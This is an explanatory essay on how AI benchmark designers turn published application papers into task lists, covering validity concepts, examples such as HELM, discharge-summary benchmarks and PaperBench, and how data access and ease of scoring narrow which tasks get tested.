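# Deriving AI benchmark tasks from published applications, and the risk of testing researchers' assumptions

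## What is a task formulation, and why look for one in published applications?

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a task, a set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use together to compare AI systems. Benchmarks began as a shared measure for people who build models. Companies now also advertise with the scores, and Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* that the audience has spread from model developers to people in many other fields. Those readers have reason to want tasks that resemble real work. One way to find such tasks is to survey published applications of a method or model and turn the problems in them into a task list. The list may describe what people in the field need or what researchers found convenient to study, and telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the papers.

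### One activity, several tests

One example is the discharge summary, which hospital staff write when a patient leaves. It records what happened during the stay and what should happen next, such as changes of medication and follow-up visits. The profile *Hospitalists*, a task list for physicians who look after hospital inpatients, contains the line "Write patient discharge summaries and send them to primary care physicians." But clinical experts consulted for *CareTransition-Audit* (Dasula, Desikan and colleagues, 2026) said that in practice several people write a summary in pieces as the patient moves between wards and staff rotate, and that they add much of the text close to discharge. Nurses then use it to teach the patient and family, and the next doctor may not have time to read it.

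*Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes "Discharge Me!", a competition that tested AI systems on writing two sections of a discharge summary, the hospital course and the instructions for the patient. Each system received the rest of the patient's record. The organisers picked these sections because clinicians cannot readily copy them from earlier notes. They scored each entry on 250 hidden cases by averaging eight automatic measures of how closely its wording and facts matched the clinician's own text. Six clinicians then reviewed the work of the six best teams. The organisers also had to make some guesses about the input. They included diagnosis codes from the emergency department, but conceded that a discharging clinician might not yet have the final codes.

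Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, instead had models write the whole summary from the clinical notes that came before it. They split the physicians' summaries for 200 admissions into 33,522 separate facts and found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8% of them. A model that recovered every supported fact would therefore still miss more than four fifths of what the physicians wrote. The missing facts need not be wrong: they may come from decisions made at discharge, from talking to the patient, or from clinical judgement. (A language model did the matching, under a strict rule that counted only direct support, so the exact percentage depends on that rule.)

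Another test, *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), starts from finished summaries. It gives models one to five of them for each of 967 patients, followed by a series of multiple-choice questions with five options each. Half of the 16,072 questions are about the content, and half are about which section of which summary contains the evidence. The researchers chose multiple choice because a simple rule can grade it consistently and at scale, without paying experts to read every answer. Dasula and colleagues also start from a finished summary, but their models check it against 46 questions about completeness, and the score measures agreement with one clinician's labels on 50 summaries.

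Each of these is a different task formulation, which is the exact version of a task that researchers test, including its input, required output, available context and criterion of success. The choice of formulation changes the results. Kim and colleagues found that models that did well on an earlier benchmark of single questions about patient records did not reliably do well on their chained questions, though both benchmarks use discharge summaries.

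A practitioner is a person who does the work that a benchmark is said to represent, whether or not that person publishes. In this example, the physician and the nurse are practitioners. The application literature consists of published papers that report using a method or model on a problem in some field, rather than proposing methods. A proxy task is a simpler task that researchers test in place of the real one. Whether a task is a proxy depends on what work the benchmark is said to represent. Multiple-choice questions about finished summaries are fairly close to the work of a doctor who reads a patient's history, but far from the work of writing the summary.

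Proxy tasks can give misleading results. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy with the real task. Participants looked at pictures of meals. In the proxy version, they predicted whether a simulated AI would judge the fat content to be above a given level. In the real version, they made that judgement themselves, with the AI's advice. The AI explained itself either by showing similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy version, participants trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, but in the real version they trusted and preferred those that listed ingredients.

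### Two reasons for testing a task

Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, treats a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A verbal description states how the two should be related, and a dataset gives examples. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, extend this scheme to machine learning in general and draw from it two reasons why a task might be worth testing, both of which can apply to the same task. The task may map directly onto a use, as speech transcription does, or success on it may reveal a capability that a system could use elsewhere.

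The value of a use-based benchmark depends on its realism. Paullada and colleagues require that the task closely match its real-world use and that the dataset represent the data a system would receive in deployment. "Discharge Me!" is a use-based benchmark because its organisers justify it by the hours that clinicians spend on paperwork. That justification weakens if the benchmark's inputs differ from the information a clinician has at discharge.

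The capability argument, which Schlangen spells out for language, takes more steps. Let $C_T$ be the set of capabilities that an agent needs for task $T$, and $C_L$ the set that competent language users possess and use. If $C_T \subseteq C_L$, then a system that acquires $C_T$ has moved some way towards competent language use. For this argument to work, success on the task must depend on the capabilities in question. Schlangen cites an early dataset for visual question answering, in which systems answer questions about photographs. Models performed competitively on it without seeing the photographs. The designer must also be able to describe the capability without referring to the task, because every task tests the ability to do that task. Finally, what a system has learned must transfer to other tasks that need the same capability.

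That argument doesn't require a realistic task. A puzzle nobody would need solved can still be a good test of a capability if there is evidence for transfer. In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) make roughly this concession about a game in which the player finds a hidden object in a picture by asking yes-or-no questions. They doubt that people would naturally use such an interface and think such games are poorly suited to measuring small improvements, but they accept them as a way to explore new ideas about learning.

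Many researchers take the capability approach. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 capability domains with 91 subskills and sorted 15,934 papers on language models into them. Language and meaning accounted for 22.3% of the papers and reasoning for 21.3%, while six domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. This kind of classification can show which capabilities researchers neglect, but not which jobs they neglect. Anyone who presents a reasoning score as evidence about hospital work needs to show that the skill transfers to that work or use a realistic test.

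### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists developed a vocabulary for such gaps between a test and a claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied it in a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about what it is said to measure. Content validity is how well the tasks represent all the important parts of what is being measured. Ecological validity is how closely test conditions resemble the setting in which people will use the system.

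The content validity of a task list depends mostly on which tasks are on it, and its ecological validity on how the designer formulated each one. The visual question-answering dataset shows how easily a task can lose ecological validity. The task was partly inspired by the wish to help blind people, but, as de Vries and colleagues recount, the questions came from sighted crowd workers who were told to stump a "smart robot". *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) divides realism into content and style, since a test question can have plausible content but wording that no user would type, or the reverse. Readers of scores seldom check any of this. According to *BenchBrowser* (2026), practitioners often assume that a public benchmark is a reliable proxy for their own use.

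### Where task lists come from

Published applications are one of several sources of benchmark tasks, and designers often combine sources. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) took 102 tasks from 44 peer-reviewed publications in four disciplines. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined data from the literature with experts' unpublished projects, and kept only 98 of 647 candidate tasks after checks for validity, realism, completeness and reliable grading.

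Earlier benchmarks are a second source. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from existing ones, and that 7.7% took all their items from another benchmark. *RepBench* (2026), for example, collected 13,427 benchmark papers, extracted what each one set out to measure, and grouped the results into 182 categories. These categories served as its sampling frame, the set of sources from which tasks could have come. A frame built from benchmark papers can't yield tasks that measure anything benchmark designers haven't already thought of measuring.

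Records of what users do with a working system would be closer to practice. De Vries and colleagues note that companies have such logs but rarely publish them, to protect customers' privacy and because the data are commercially valuable.

Occupational databases start from jobs instead. O*NET, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, covers 923 occupations and has more than 19,000 task statements, linked to over 2,000 detailed work activities. Workers and occupational experts rate each task's importance, relevance and frequency, and the August release has new ratings for 205 occupations (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026). Few papers contain anything like a frequency rating. OpenAI also started from occupations when it built the GDPval benchmark, which covers most of the official work activities of 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias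 and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

Designers can also ask practitioners which tasks to test. Before a day-long workshop with 23 people from journalism, Li and colleagues surveyed them on how important it was to test AI on various newsroom tasks. The ratings and earlier research led to six use cases, including summarisation and fact checking. The organisers had deliberately invited people with experience of AI tools for news, so reporters who avoid such tools would have had little say.

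The last source is the designers' own ideas. New handcrafted items appear in 43.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, more than items from any other source.

### Why the literature attracts designers

Papers are easier to obtain than most of these. They are public, and a designer can search thousands of them without signing a data agreement or recruiting anyone. Citing a peer-reviewed paper beside each task also gives a sceptical reader some assurance that a researcher once cared about the answer. Because the text is searchable, software can do the collecting. AI agents created the tasks in *AutoSciBench* (2026) from questions in three existing benchmarks and from analytical workflows extracted from the scientific literature.

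The strongest attraction of published applications is probably that a paper already states its problem as inputs and outputs. In one of the tasks that Chen and colleagues adapted, the system must train a model on a named dataset of drugs to predict each drug's toxicity and regulatory approval, and save the predictions to a file. The system passes if the model reaches 0.77 on a standard measure of how well it separates positive from negative cases. The code had been released with the source publication, but the benchmark's designers still had to adapt it, prepare the data and set the pass mark. The hospitalists' line about discharge summaries, by contrast, names an activity that physicians perform but doesn't specify which notes the writer has, how long the summary should be or what would make it good.

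Chen and colleagues asked nine subject experts to check 106 candidate tasks. Based on the experts' feedback, they revised 41 of the instructions but dropped only three tasks as unrepresentative of scientific work in the experts' disciplines. This is decent evidence that tasks taken from papers are part of real scientific work, though it doesn't show how much of that work never reaches a paper.

### An early complaint

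Researchers worried about ready-made problems long before language models. In 1992 Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, complained that his colleagues computed accuracy on a standard collection of datasets, the UCI archive, "without regard to performance on a larger external task". Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, quantified this problem by surveying 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of these, 148 included experiments (97%, although the paper prints 93%). Among those 148, 57 (39%) used synthetic data, 55 (37%) used the UCI archive, and 34 (23%) used only these two sources. Just one of the 148 interpreted its results in the context of the field that the data came from.

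Wagstaff's examples were the archive's iris and mushroom datasets. Many researchers had competed to classify them, with no visible effect on botany or mycology, and Wagstaff wondered whether scientists in those fields even needed such a classifier. Wagstaff's explanation was partly that almost none of the researchers knew the relevant science, and partly that they had little incentive to consider usefulness, since reviewers never asked why an author had chosen a dataset or what an improvement would be worth.

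The figures come from one conference in one year and don't describe benchmarks today. But Bean and colleagues still found that a sizeable minority of the benchmarks they examined used convenience sampling, which means choosing items because they are easy to obtain. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (2024) likewise describes the mainstream as research that starts from methods, and notes that three datasets and testbeds it gives as examples drew 26,000 citations in 2023 alone.

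Wagstaff's remedies included involving domain experts and considering a problem's likely impact before working on it. Surveying application papers partly achieves this, because each paper connects its data to a field and a purpose. But Wagstaff had also heard from other researchers that the archive left young scientists without practice in formulating problems. A designer who borrows from application papers still starts from a formulation someone else chose for their own reasons.

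## How do designers turn a body of papers into a list of tasks?

Designers who survey a literature for tasks follow roughly the same procedure, though they differ in how much of it they document. They choose a corpus, search and screen it, extract tasks from the papers, merge duplicates and group what remains. Then they discard the tasks they can't test, match the others to datasets and write the version that a model will be given. Each step, even one that seems routine, involves a decision that can add or remove tasks.

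### From papers to a taxonomy

When designers choose a corpus, they decide which publications count as evidence that somebody wants a task done, and therefore which tasks they can draw on. For *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) searched five databases for papers on social scientists' use of language models to label text. For *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) needed tasks in which an AI agent has to find and run a specialist scientific model. They asked an AI search tool for papers on such models in astronomy, medicine and other sciences, and then followed the references in survey articles. These papers propose models, so they are not application literature. A task from one of them shows that somebody built a model to estimate, say, how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red, but not whether astronomers use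 it.

Designers need a rule for which papers to include. Baumann and colleagues narrowed 1,592 papers to 93 that either benchmark language models on annotation in the social sciences or give guidance on it. But they went back to all 1,592 to compile tasks for their own experiments, which makes sense because a paper can contain a good annotation task without meeting that rule. Wiedmann and colleagues used software for much of the screening, selecting 255 candidates from 550 papers based on automatic annotations.

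The designer must then decide how much to record about each task. A full record includes the user, the user's goal, the system's input, the expected output, and how to judge whether the result is good enough. *BenCSSmark* (Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Annina Claesson that can be recorded this way. The user is a researcher who studies how citizens write to politicians online. The goal is to measure what proportion of the messages are critical or supportive, rather than only how many are hateful. Each input is a message and each output is a category. No existing tool drew these distinctions, so Claesson built a classifier.

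The success criterion is probably the easiest part of the record to get wrong. Claesson needed accurate proportions, but a benchmark would normally count how many messages a model labels correctly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are supportive. One model misses 40 of them and wrongly marks 40 others as supportive, so it makes 80 mistakes but still gets the proportion right, at 10%. A second model misses the same 40 but wrongly marks no others, so it makes only 40 mistakes but puts the proportion at 6%. An ordinary leaderboard would rank the second model higher, even though the first would have been more useful to Claesson.

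Many surveys record much less than this. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) covers research on code review, in which programmers check each other's changes to software. Two researchers gave each paper a short label for its central objective, based mainly on the abstract and introduction, and used written rules to tell similar tasks apart. This is a reasonable way to map a research field, but abstracts often leave out what information the user had and what counted as success, so a designer building tests from such a map would have to go back to the full papers.

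To merge duplicates, a designer must decide when two tasks are the same. Chatelain and colleagues discuss frame detection, which means identifying the angle from which a text presents an issue. They argue that a social scientist would be unlikely to equate frame detection in today's social media posts with frame detection in newspapers from the first half of the twentieth century, since progress on one wouldn't count as progress on the other. Merging the two shortens the list, but the resulting test may be of no use to a historian of the press.

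Grouping raises a similar problem, because designers often pick one or two tasks to represent each group. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a review of how researchers who study software use language models, groups tasks by the model's role. Seventeen tasks fall under "semantic classifier", where the model sorts inputs into predefined categories, and five under "structured data extractor". Such groups are convenient for people who build models, but they don't show what the labels are for. Chatelain and colleagues therefore classify each of their tasks twice, by its usual name in natural language processing (NLP) and by the concept the social scientist wanted to capture. One of their datasets tests coreference resolution, which means working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing, and its concept is the political leaning of the sources that newspapers cite.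 Under the NLP name alone, it would look interchangeable with any other coreference dataset.

### From a taxonomy to a test

What a designer discards as infeasible depends on the models, the data and the budget. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents on spatial analysis, the kind of work that people do with digital maps. Its designers started from the 50 cases of an earlier benchmark and dropped ten that relied on closed data or proprietary file formats. They then added 13 difficult tasks from textbooks, because the old list was weak on subjects such as hydrology. A repair like this depends on someone noticing the gap. The designers of *GISAgentBench* (2026) took a different route and drew 349 tasks from questions that practitioners had asked on the website GIS Stack Exchange. Of these, 63 concern terrain and hydrology, which is some evidence that the gap was worth filling. (People post questions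 about work that gives them trouble, so such a site isn't a full record of what they do either.)

Next, the designer looks for a dataset for each remaining task and decides how much mismatch to tolerate. Finally, the designer chooses the test's size, wording and format. Wiedmann and colleagues reproduced an evaluation from each source paper, but shrank it where necessary so that an agent could finish within five minutes, their shortest time limit. Their galaxy task has 20 images. Designers who turn single papers into test items, as in *ResearchGym* (2026) and *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), have less need for merging or grouping.

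### HELM: a list from conference tracks

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), gives an early and unusually explicit account of task selection. In HELM, a scenario combines a task with a domain, such as news or clinical notes, and a language. Liang and colleagues wanted to set out the whole space of scenarios before choosing any, so that readers could see what was missing. Before HELM, developers tested their models on such different datasets that the average model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. Liang and colleagues ran 30 models on the same scenarios under the same conditions.

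Liang and colleagues found it difficult to derive a space of tasks from first principles, so they started from the 22 tracks into which ACL 2022, a major NLP conference, sorted its submissions. For each track, they listed the "canonical" tasks. The summarisation track gave them summarisation and sentence compression. The syntax track gave them six tasks, including part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. They acknowledged that choosing the canonical tasks was somewhat subjective, and explained that they limited themselves to these tasks to keep the process manageable.

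Five of the 22 tracks produced no tasks, including "NLP Applications", which is probably where a reader would first look for practical uses of language technology. That track's result isn't surprising given the method, because a task becomes canonical when many researchers work on much the same version of it, and an application paper may deal with a problem that only one hospital or company has.

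The other tracks produced nearly 50 named tasks, and Liang and colleagues removed most of them with two filters. First, they dropped machine translation and anything involving images or speech as infeasible, because they were testing models that handled English text. Second, they kept only tasks they judged to be "user-facing", which they expected to account for much of the direct social impact of language models. This excluded natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), which they thought was generally not the subject of applications. It also excluded classical steps inside larger systems, such as part-of-speech tagging and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). They left dialogue to a companion study of interactive tasks.

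Five tasks remained: question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. Liang and colleagues added "miscellaneous text classification" to acknowledge the many less common uses. They stressed that filtering out a task did not mean it was less important.

Liang and colleagues' choice of datasets then gave the six tasks very unequal weight. Question answering accounts for nine of the 16 core scenarios, counting two versions of one dataset separately, and sentiment analysis for one. They used only one dataset for sentiment analysis because they lacked the engineering time for more. They picked film reviews from the website IMDB because these came with a "contrast set", a collection of slightly edited items that let them measure robustness in a way they otherwise found difficult. They selected summarisation because people use it, but they chose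 two collections of news articles for it because researchers had studied these most closely for whether summaries stay faithful to the source. They encouraged others to add domains where there is more demand for summaries.

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks NLP researchers have traditionally studied are not the only ones, "or even the most societally/economically impactful". By 2022, companies such as OpenAI and Cohere were selling access to language models, and their customers were using them in ways that the conference tracks didn't cover. Some of these uses were entirely new. Liang and colleagues argued that nobody thinks of certain tasks until the technology is good enough to suggest them. If they are right, even a careful survey of past publications will always miss the uses that the next generation of models makes possible. Designers can only repeat the survey or add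 other sources. For example, the designers of MedHELM, a later medical benchmark in the same family, consulted clinicians.

### A list from social science research

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) started from applications. They wanted to know whether language models could do some of the labelling and explaining required in computational social science, which uses computational methods to study behaviour and language. For each of six fields (history, literature, linguistics, political science, psychology and sociology), they described what researchers study, cited computational work on the subject and named the text analysis that would help. Historians study events, for instance, so they can use a system that finds events in documents and extracts the time, place, cause and participants. Political scientists study how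 politicians frame issues and persuade people, which calls for detecting ideology, stance and persuasive strategies.

Ziems and colleagues describe this as a survey of the "current needs" of researchers, but their sources are published research, and one author both reviewed the literature and selected the tasks. They also say they focused on the "most tractable" kinds of text analysis. The result might be better described as a well-informed selection of tasks that social scientists had already tried to do with computers and that a language model could plausibly attempt.

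The final suite has 25 tasks according to the abstract and 24 according to the introduction. The detailed breakdown adds up to 25: ten tasks that classify single utterances, six for conversations, four for whole documents and five in which the model writes something, such as an explanation of a figure of speech. Ziems and colleagues call the selection representative of the needs they surveyed, though not exhaustive.

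Designers chose tasks largely according to what was available, beginning with what the models could do. Literary scholars study themes, often with topic modelling, a family of statistical methods that find groups of words recurring across a large collection of texts. Ziems and colleagues left this out because they considered mining massive datasets largely beyond language models, which could process only a limited amount of text at once and needed computation that grew with the square of the text's length. That was a fair reason not to test the models of 2023 on it, but it had no bearing on whether scholars needed the analysis. The reason has also weakened, since the Qwen models that Wiedmann and colleagues used in 2026 accept 262,144 tokens, or short pieces of text, which is enough for a long novel but not for an archive. A designer who reused the 2023 list today would still leave out topic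 modelling.

The supply of labelled data mattered at least as much. Psychologists study personality, but MyPersonality, the most influential dataset for modelling it, was no longer available, so Ziems and colleagues tested things that personality influences, such as what people find funny or persuasive. For dialect, they chose a dataset of Indian English in which a model must recognise 22 grammatical features, such as a missing preposition in "Two years I stayed alone". They chose it because Indian English has many speakers but few language resources, and because the dataset was one of the few that a domain expert had labelled by hand. Expert labels for emotion were also uncommon, so for that task they settled for Twitter posts with weak labels. Most of the conversation tasks came from a single software toolkit, ConvoKit.

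Some needs changed considerably when designers turned them into tests. The historian's wish to find events became two tasks. For event detection, Ziems and colleagues used stories written by crowdworkers, such as one about a family reunion, and chose the simplest version of the task, in which the model decides whether a sentence describes a new event. In the other task, which uses news articles, the model must also identify participants and places. The sociologist's interest in power became the task of deciding whether a Wikipedia editor is an administrator, based on the editor's comments in discussions. Administrators do differ in status from other editors, and a researcher can look up who they are. But a model could learn to spot them from habits peculiar to Wikipedia and be of little help with, for example, emails inside a company.

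Ziems and colleagues turned most of the classification tasks into multiple-choice questions and told models to choose an option even when uncertain. This made the answers easy for software to read, but it meant models couldn't set a hard case aside for discussion, as human annotators often can. They used at most 500 items per task and averaged the results over five wordings of each prompt.

### Categories and applications

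Liang and colleagues surveyed a research community's categories, while Ziems and colleagues surveyed its applications. The difference is clearest where their subjects overlap, in "Computational Social Science and Cultural Analytics", another of the five ACL tracks for which HELM's table lists no canonical tasks. A year later, Ziems and colleagues found about 25 tasks in that area. The research hadn't changed much, but they had looked for what social scientists were trying to find out, which didn't depend on the field having agreed on a standard set of problems.

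The two groups also implicitly disagree about who the users are. Liang and colleagues listed event extraction among the canonical tasks but then filtered it out. Ziems and colleagues kept it because historians want the events themselves. HELM treats named entity recognition as an intermediate step, whereas Ziems and colleagues mention it as a way for literary scholars to identify the settings of stories. They left it out too, but only because they considered it solved. Whether a task is user-facing therefore depends on the user. A scholar with 500 novels may want only the list of entities, which a search engine would use without showing it to the public.

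A survey of applications is thus the better source for learning what a field does, but it is harder to repeat. The ACL tracks are a short public list, so another designer could repeat Liang and colleagues' first step in an afternoon and dispute individual entries. Reading across six disciplines takes constant judgement, and a different reader would probably have cited different studies and ended up with somewhat different tasks. Both groups also relied on existing datasets for the final step, so a need that Ziems and colleagues found in their reading could enter the suite only if somebody had already labelled suitable text.

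### Newer lists

Several recent projects document their selection more fully or change what they extract. Wiedmann and colleagues are the most explicit about scope, stating that their selection aims to cover the demands of operating specialist models and "not science as a whole". After checking which candidate models had available weights and code and how well they performed, they kept four tasks, two from astrophysics and two from genomics. Each tests a different step in operating a specialist model: preparing the input, further training, processing the output, and recognising that the specialist isn't worth using. The task for the last step is a set of 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy, on which the specialist model scores 67% and the general-purpose model scores about 97% on its own. Astronomers don't need these questions answered, but the benchmark includes them because the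 experiment required a case where an agent should decline the tool.

Baumann and colleagues covered the same area as Ziems and colleagues, using a documented search and a different criterion of success. Their list contains 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, including humour detection, stance detection and the classification of political ideology. Ziems and colleagues had scored classification by how well a model's labels matched the reference labels, whereas Baumann and colleagues asked whether a social scientist using the model's labels would reach the right conclusion. They combined the tasks with 2,361 realistic hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Then they collected 13 million labels from 18 models, ran the statistical analyses and checked whether each result agreed with the one from the reference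 data.

Their measure takes into account that researchers have to choose a model, a prompt and various settings. Let $\Phi$ be the set of reasonable configurations, $\theta^*$ the correct conclusion and $\hat{\theta}(\phi)$ the conclusion that a researcher would reach with configuration $\phi$. The risk of a wrong conclusion is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\mathbb{1}[\hat{\theta}(\phi) \neq \theta^*]\big],$$

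which is the probability of error for someone who picks a reasonable configuration at random. The best models they tested in 2025 led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for half. The risk also varied greatly between tasks, from 5% for humour detection to more than 65% for ideology and frame classification with some configurations. In a regression on what predicts these errors, the characteristics of the task accounted for 21% of the explained variance and the model's labelling performance for only 8%.

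Newer models would presumably make fewer errors. The more lasting result is that labelling performance is a fairly poor predictor of whether a conclusion will hold. This is the problem in the supportive messages example, measured across 37 tasks. A designer can therefore take a task from the right paper, with the right input and output, and still miss what the researcher cared about by recording the wrong criterion. Baumann and colleagues avoided this by carrying each task through to the hypothesis test. But they still needed datasets with human labels, so their search, though much better documented, also misses work that nobody has labelled and shared.

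Chatelain and colleagues addressed that gap by building their benchmark, BenCSSmark, from 27 datasets that all come from ongoing or published social science projects. They argue that NLP research on social issues has concentrated on problems that resemble its traditional ones, such as sentiment, hate speech and stance, largely because these have commercial uses that attract funding. Ziems and colleagues' suite includes several of those problems. Chatelain and colleagues count a task as social science only if social scientists have used it and regarded it as a "first-best operationalization", meaning the best way to measure the concept within a given approach rather than a convenient stand-in. The task based on Wikipedia administrators would probably not meet that standard.

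The list contains tasks that few NLP researchers would have thought of. In one, a model has to find reform pledges in French election manifestos, using 28,215 sentences. In others, it has to spot political prophecies in radio opinion pieces or tell whether an article about music is prescriptive, as an album review is. Chatelain and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how well models perform on these tasks, which is a good reason to include them.

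Chatelain and colleagues' approach also has drawbacks. The sampling frame now depends on which social scientists they have reached, and they expect the list to grow as they contact more. All the text is in French. A single person labelled 14 of the 27 datasets, so there is no second opinion to help judge a model's disagreements with those labels. They had planned to publish everything in an open repository, but they have kept the benchmark closed for now for legal and ethical reasons, because much of the material consists of newspaper archives that belong to publishers or text that may identify individuals.

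## How do data access and ease of scoring narrow the list?

Chatelain and colleagues ran into trouble only when releasing their benchmark, but many candidate tasks drop out earlier, often without any published record. A task in a public benchmark usually needs data that the designers may share, an answer that software can check, a computing bill that other researchers can afford, a running time they can accept, and people who can write and verify the test items. These requirements are reasonable, but each one excludes a particular kind of work, whether or not anyone needs that work done.

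### What each requirement removes

The need for shareable data mostly excludes confidential work. For *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted long, realistic tasks for AI agents that operate a desktop computer. They note that people rarely publish complete professional workflows, because these often involve sensitive data, proprietary tools or the conventions of a specialist field. For ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues searched for publications with code and data released under permissive licences, which excludes studies of confidential patient records, even those typical of medical research. Designers can sometimes invent the missing records. Yuan and colleagues did so where privacy required it, and made names, dates and amounts agree across an imaginary user's emails, files and accounts. Invented records like these are safe to publish, but they contain only the complications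 that their designers thought to include.

Automatic checking removes work that has many acceptable results, or whose quality people judge rather than verify. Yuan and colleagues prefer to check the final state of files and applications with ordinary code. A language model supplies 11.53% of the total score, using yes-or-no checklists, and never more than half of the score for a single task. If they couldn't allow for all the acceptable outputs of a task in these ways, they made the instruction more precise or dropped the task. Making an instruction more precise also changes the work, because people often receive vague requests and have to find out what the other person wants. (The benchmark keeps a little of this: in six of its 108 tasks, the agent may need to ask a simulated user for help.)

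Limits on computing and running time rule out large or slow experiments, and they also matter to everyone who later runs the benchmark. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had AI agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers. They estimated that one attempt at all 20 with OpenAI's o1 model cost $8,000 in fees, plus $66 per paper for automated grading. They therefore released a cheaper variant that grades the agent's code without running it. This reduced grading to about $10 per paper and could halve the cost of the attempts, but o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. The cheaper score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full one ($0.48^2 \approx 0.23$), probably because there are many ways for plausible code to fail to reproduce a result.

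Finally, a shortage of annotators rules out work that few available people understand. Each grading scheme in PaperBench took many tens of hours to write, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to do it well. Chen and colleagues had nine graduate students adapt published programs into tasks, which took a trained annotator at least two and a half to three hours per task. The nine experts who validated the tasks were all co-authors of the paper, and their departments, such as chemistry, geography and psychology, match the benchmark's disciplines. The team may have chosen the disciplines first and then found the experts, but a field in which the designers know nobody is still unlikely to get any tasks.

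Programming meets all these requirements unusually well, because much code is public, tests can check it, and most benchmark designers can write it. This may partly explain why so many agent benchmarks focus on programming.

### How often benchmarks use real work

Bean and colleagues give the broadest picture of what benchmarks contain after such choices. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for three of the conferences). A keyword search for benchmarks and language models left 2,189 papers, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these and kept 445 that each introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark and reported how language models performed on it.

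The reviewers followed a coding scheme with questions about what the designers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims based on the results. One reviewer coded each paper, and a second sorted the answers into a simplified list of options, which the first then verified. To test the scheme, the team reviewed a random 46 papers twice and calculated the Brennan–Prediger kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. For a question with $k$ options on which two reviewers agree in a share $p_o$ of cases, it is

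$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k},$$

so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The average over 30 questions was .524. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean that two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time, and on a question with four options, about 64%. That is moderate agreement, so differences of a few percentage points in the results probably don't mean much.

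Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer a question in plain English. Partly real tasks appeared in 32.3%, for example shopping requests from real people that an agent carries out on a mock website. Representative tasks, such as exam-style science questions, appeared in 36.9%. Constructed tasks appeared in 40.7%, and 28.5% of the benchmarks had no other kind. In one constructed task, a model reads fictional conversations and answers questions about what the participants believe. (The categories overlap because a benchmark can contain several kinds of task.)

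Convenience sampling was the only method of choosing items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several in another 27.0%. That makes about 39% in all, although the paper later gives the total as 27.0%. At least part of the sampling was targeted in 55.2% of the benchmarks, meaning that designers defined a range of tasks and picked items to cover it, and 17.1% used random sampling. The 42.6% that reused data from earlier benchmarks inherited the earlier designers' choices, and benchmarks that reuse exam questions inherit the exam writers' choices in the same way. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

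The benchmarks also tended to use scoring methods that are easy to check. Exact matching, which compares a response with a stored answer, appeared in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only measure in 40.7%. Only 13.0% used human ratings. Bean and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions are also open to gaming and rarely resemble real use.

These figures are what one would expect if convenience and easy scoring shape benchmarks, but they don't prove it, because the reviewers recorded what designers did and not which alternatives they rejected. Sometimes a constructed task is the best way to isolate an ability. The sample also leaves out benchmarks in specialist venues and those that industrial laboratories release without peer review or never publish. Some of these may be closer to real work, since companies can use their own customers' data and pay professionals to write tasks.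 The papers stop in 2024, before PaperBench, GDPval and OSWorld 2.0.

### When single papers become test items

Projects that turn individual papers into test items show the filters most clearly, because their designers often record what they rejected. Starace and colleagues started with the papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected as spotlights or talks, which they considered representative of contemporary AI research. They excluded theory, position papers and new software libraries. They also excluded experiments that needed several machines, work that depended on closed models such as GPT-4, and studies that had to collect new data from people. The paper itself had to contain enough detail for someone to rebuild the experiment.

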